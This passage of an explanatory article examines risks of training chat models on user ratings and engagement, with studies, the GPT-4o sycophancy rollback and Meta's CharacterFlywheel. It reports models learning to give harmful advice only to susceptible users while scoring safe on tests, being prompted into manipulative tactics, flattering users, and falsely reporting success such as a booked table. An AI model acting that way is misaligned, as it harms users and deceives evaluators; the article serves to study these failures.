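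Standard tests showed little of this harmful behavior. On two measures of sycophancy and one of toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 before training. When all users were susceptible, adding safety data to the training lowered the scores to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so the model looked safer than the original even though it still gave the harmful advice.

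This is an early result with a small model, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The stored histories also made susceptible users unusually easy to recognize. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could recognize them from subtler clues, but in some cases it had more trouble telling users apart. Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence from real people, but Carroll later helped write the critique of that study's training set-up. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to identify susceptible users if their ratings are available for training and something in the conversation distinguishes them, but it is still unknown how many real users would reward harmful advice.

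*CogManip* (2026) measured manipulation more directly. It instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to steer the user toward an option, prolong the conversation or increase the user's dependence. The instructions shifted the models toward emotional tactics that weaken people's autonomy and resistance. Because the goal came from a prompt, this doesn't show that training on ratings would produce the same tactics, but it does show that the models could already use them.

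*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much people's beliefs and behavior change, and some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. Such tests address a weakness of the older benchmarks, but they could still miss harm that a model directs only at susceptible people. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Even when the sample does include some, the test can detect this targeting only if the model can tell who they are.

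### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when user ratings become part of the reward for a widely used model. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that this behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

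The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can favor agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed on their own.

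Several expert testers told OpenAI before release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the choice to release, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault that users liked. Krueger and colleagues had found a similar risk in choosing between versions of a recommender by their performance.

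In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it could also make lasting influence more rewarding, as it did for assistant B. In its later account, OpenAI put more emphasis on judgment before release and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

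Most flattery may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares models after successive training stages and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing a reward makes sycophancy worse if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Suppose 30% of a model's replies flatter the user. Training toward the top-scoring replies will increase flattery if 50% of them flatter, and reduce it if only 20% do. The two findings are compatible because a model can already be inclined to flatter when reward training begins. Adding user ratings to the reward can then change which replies score highest.

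### Why Meta stopped short of direct training on ratings

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why ratings make a poor reward. The paper describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers on real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

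Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the final concrete answer, so the classifier scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, which made the classifier score flattery too highly. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could be accurate by recognizing the type. The classifier also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest reply.

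Meta's ratings discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward for edits encouraged too many. When a model is trained on user reactions, how often it asks questions may therefore depend more on how the developer scores them than on whether users find them helpful.

Nie and colleagues use the predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they rely mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. A reward based on those preferences can fail too, as it did with version 12. A reward model built on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, but a second one built on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Engagement fell by 2.9% among people who used the product. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

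Meta's training, like Cursor's, needs fresh data. Starting from conversations with the latest model instead of older models raised engagement per active user by 10.6%. But the training is single-turn, so nobody responds to the model's new replies until Meta releases the next version.

Nie and colleagues measure success by engagement. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how widely people used the product and 19.4% in how much they used it. These results are good evidence that a company can train a chat model to keep people talking, but a week of usage data can't show whether the extra conversation did users any good.

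Training on real conversations also raises privacy concerns. Meta uses automated checks to find high-risk identifiers and remove information that could identify someone before the conversations reach annotators or are used for training. Profiles that summarize a user's whole history make privacy harder to protect, and Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalization to future work.

### Which signals are easiest to raise without helping

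The signals differ in how much has to go right for the user before the score rises.

| Signal | How it can rise without helping | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | flattery, agreement, or a false report of success | the user has to notice the fault before rating |
| Continued conversation | emotional pressure, or an answer left incomplete | the user's patience |
| Fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | users give up, or don't notice the fault | some users complain |
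| Edits that last | the model makes only safe edits, or nobody checks them | the code has to keep working |
| Outcomes reported later | only satisfied users report, or the model changes what they count as success | events outside the conversation |

Suppose an assistant falsely claims to have booked a table. The user may give a thumbs-up and will have no reason to complain in the next message. The lie lowers the score only if the developer asks for feedback again after the user has arrived at the restaurant. When an assistant edits a program, the user may discover a serious error within minutes or not for months.

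Users' follow-up messages are harder for a model to exploit when developers use their content than when they only count the unhappy ones. Suppose 20 of 100 users would complain, but the model's replies lead five of them to give up instead. The complaint rate falls from 20% to 15%, though nobody is better off. If a user asks for a missing figure, the developer can see what to fix, and the model gains nothing by provoking the request.

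Optimizing for a quick signal can even make the long-term outcome worse. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test in which an online marketplace randomly sent users one of about five push notifications. Users who produced more of a same-day signal were also more likely to convert within 30 days, so the signal looked like a good reward. But notifications that scored higher on the signal tended to have lower 30-day conversion, with a correlation of about −0.8. Five messages are too few for a precise estimate, and notifications are much simpler than conversations. The same problem could occur in chat, where users who benefit more from an assistant may give more thumbs-ups, even if the style of reply that earns the most thumbs-ups helps them least.

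Later outcomes are scarcer and harder to attribute to a particular reply. Cursor's users usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks in the background. They also expect it to become clearer, because users will be judging a complete result. Where good outcomes take weeks to appear, a developer could train on quick signals and regularly check that the version with the best quick scores also leads to the best outcomes. To check this, the developer could randomly assign users to versions and compare their outcomes, preferably using measures that don't depend on the user's opinion.
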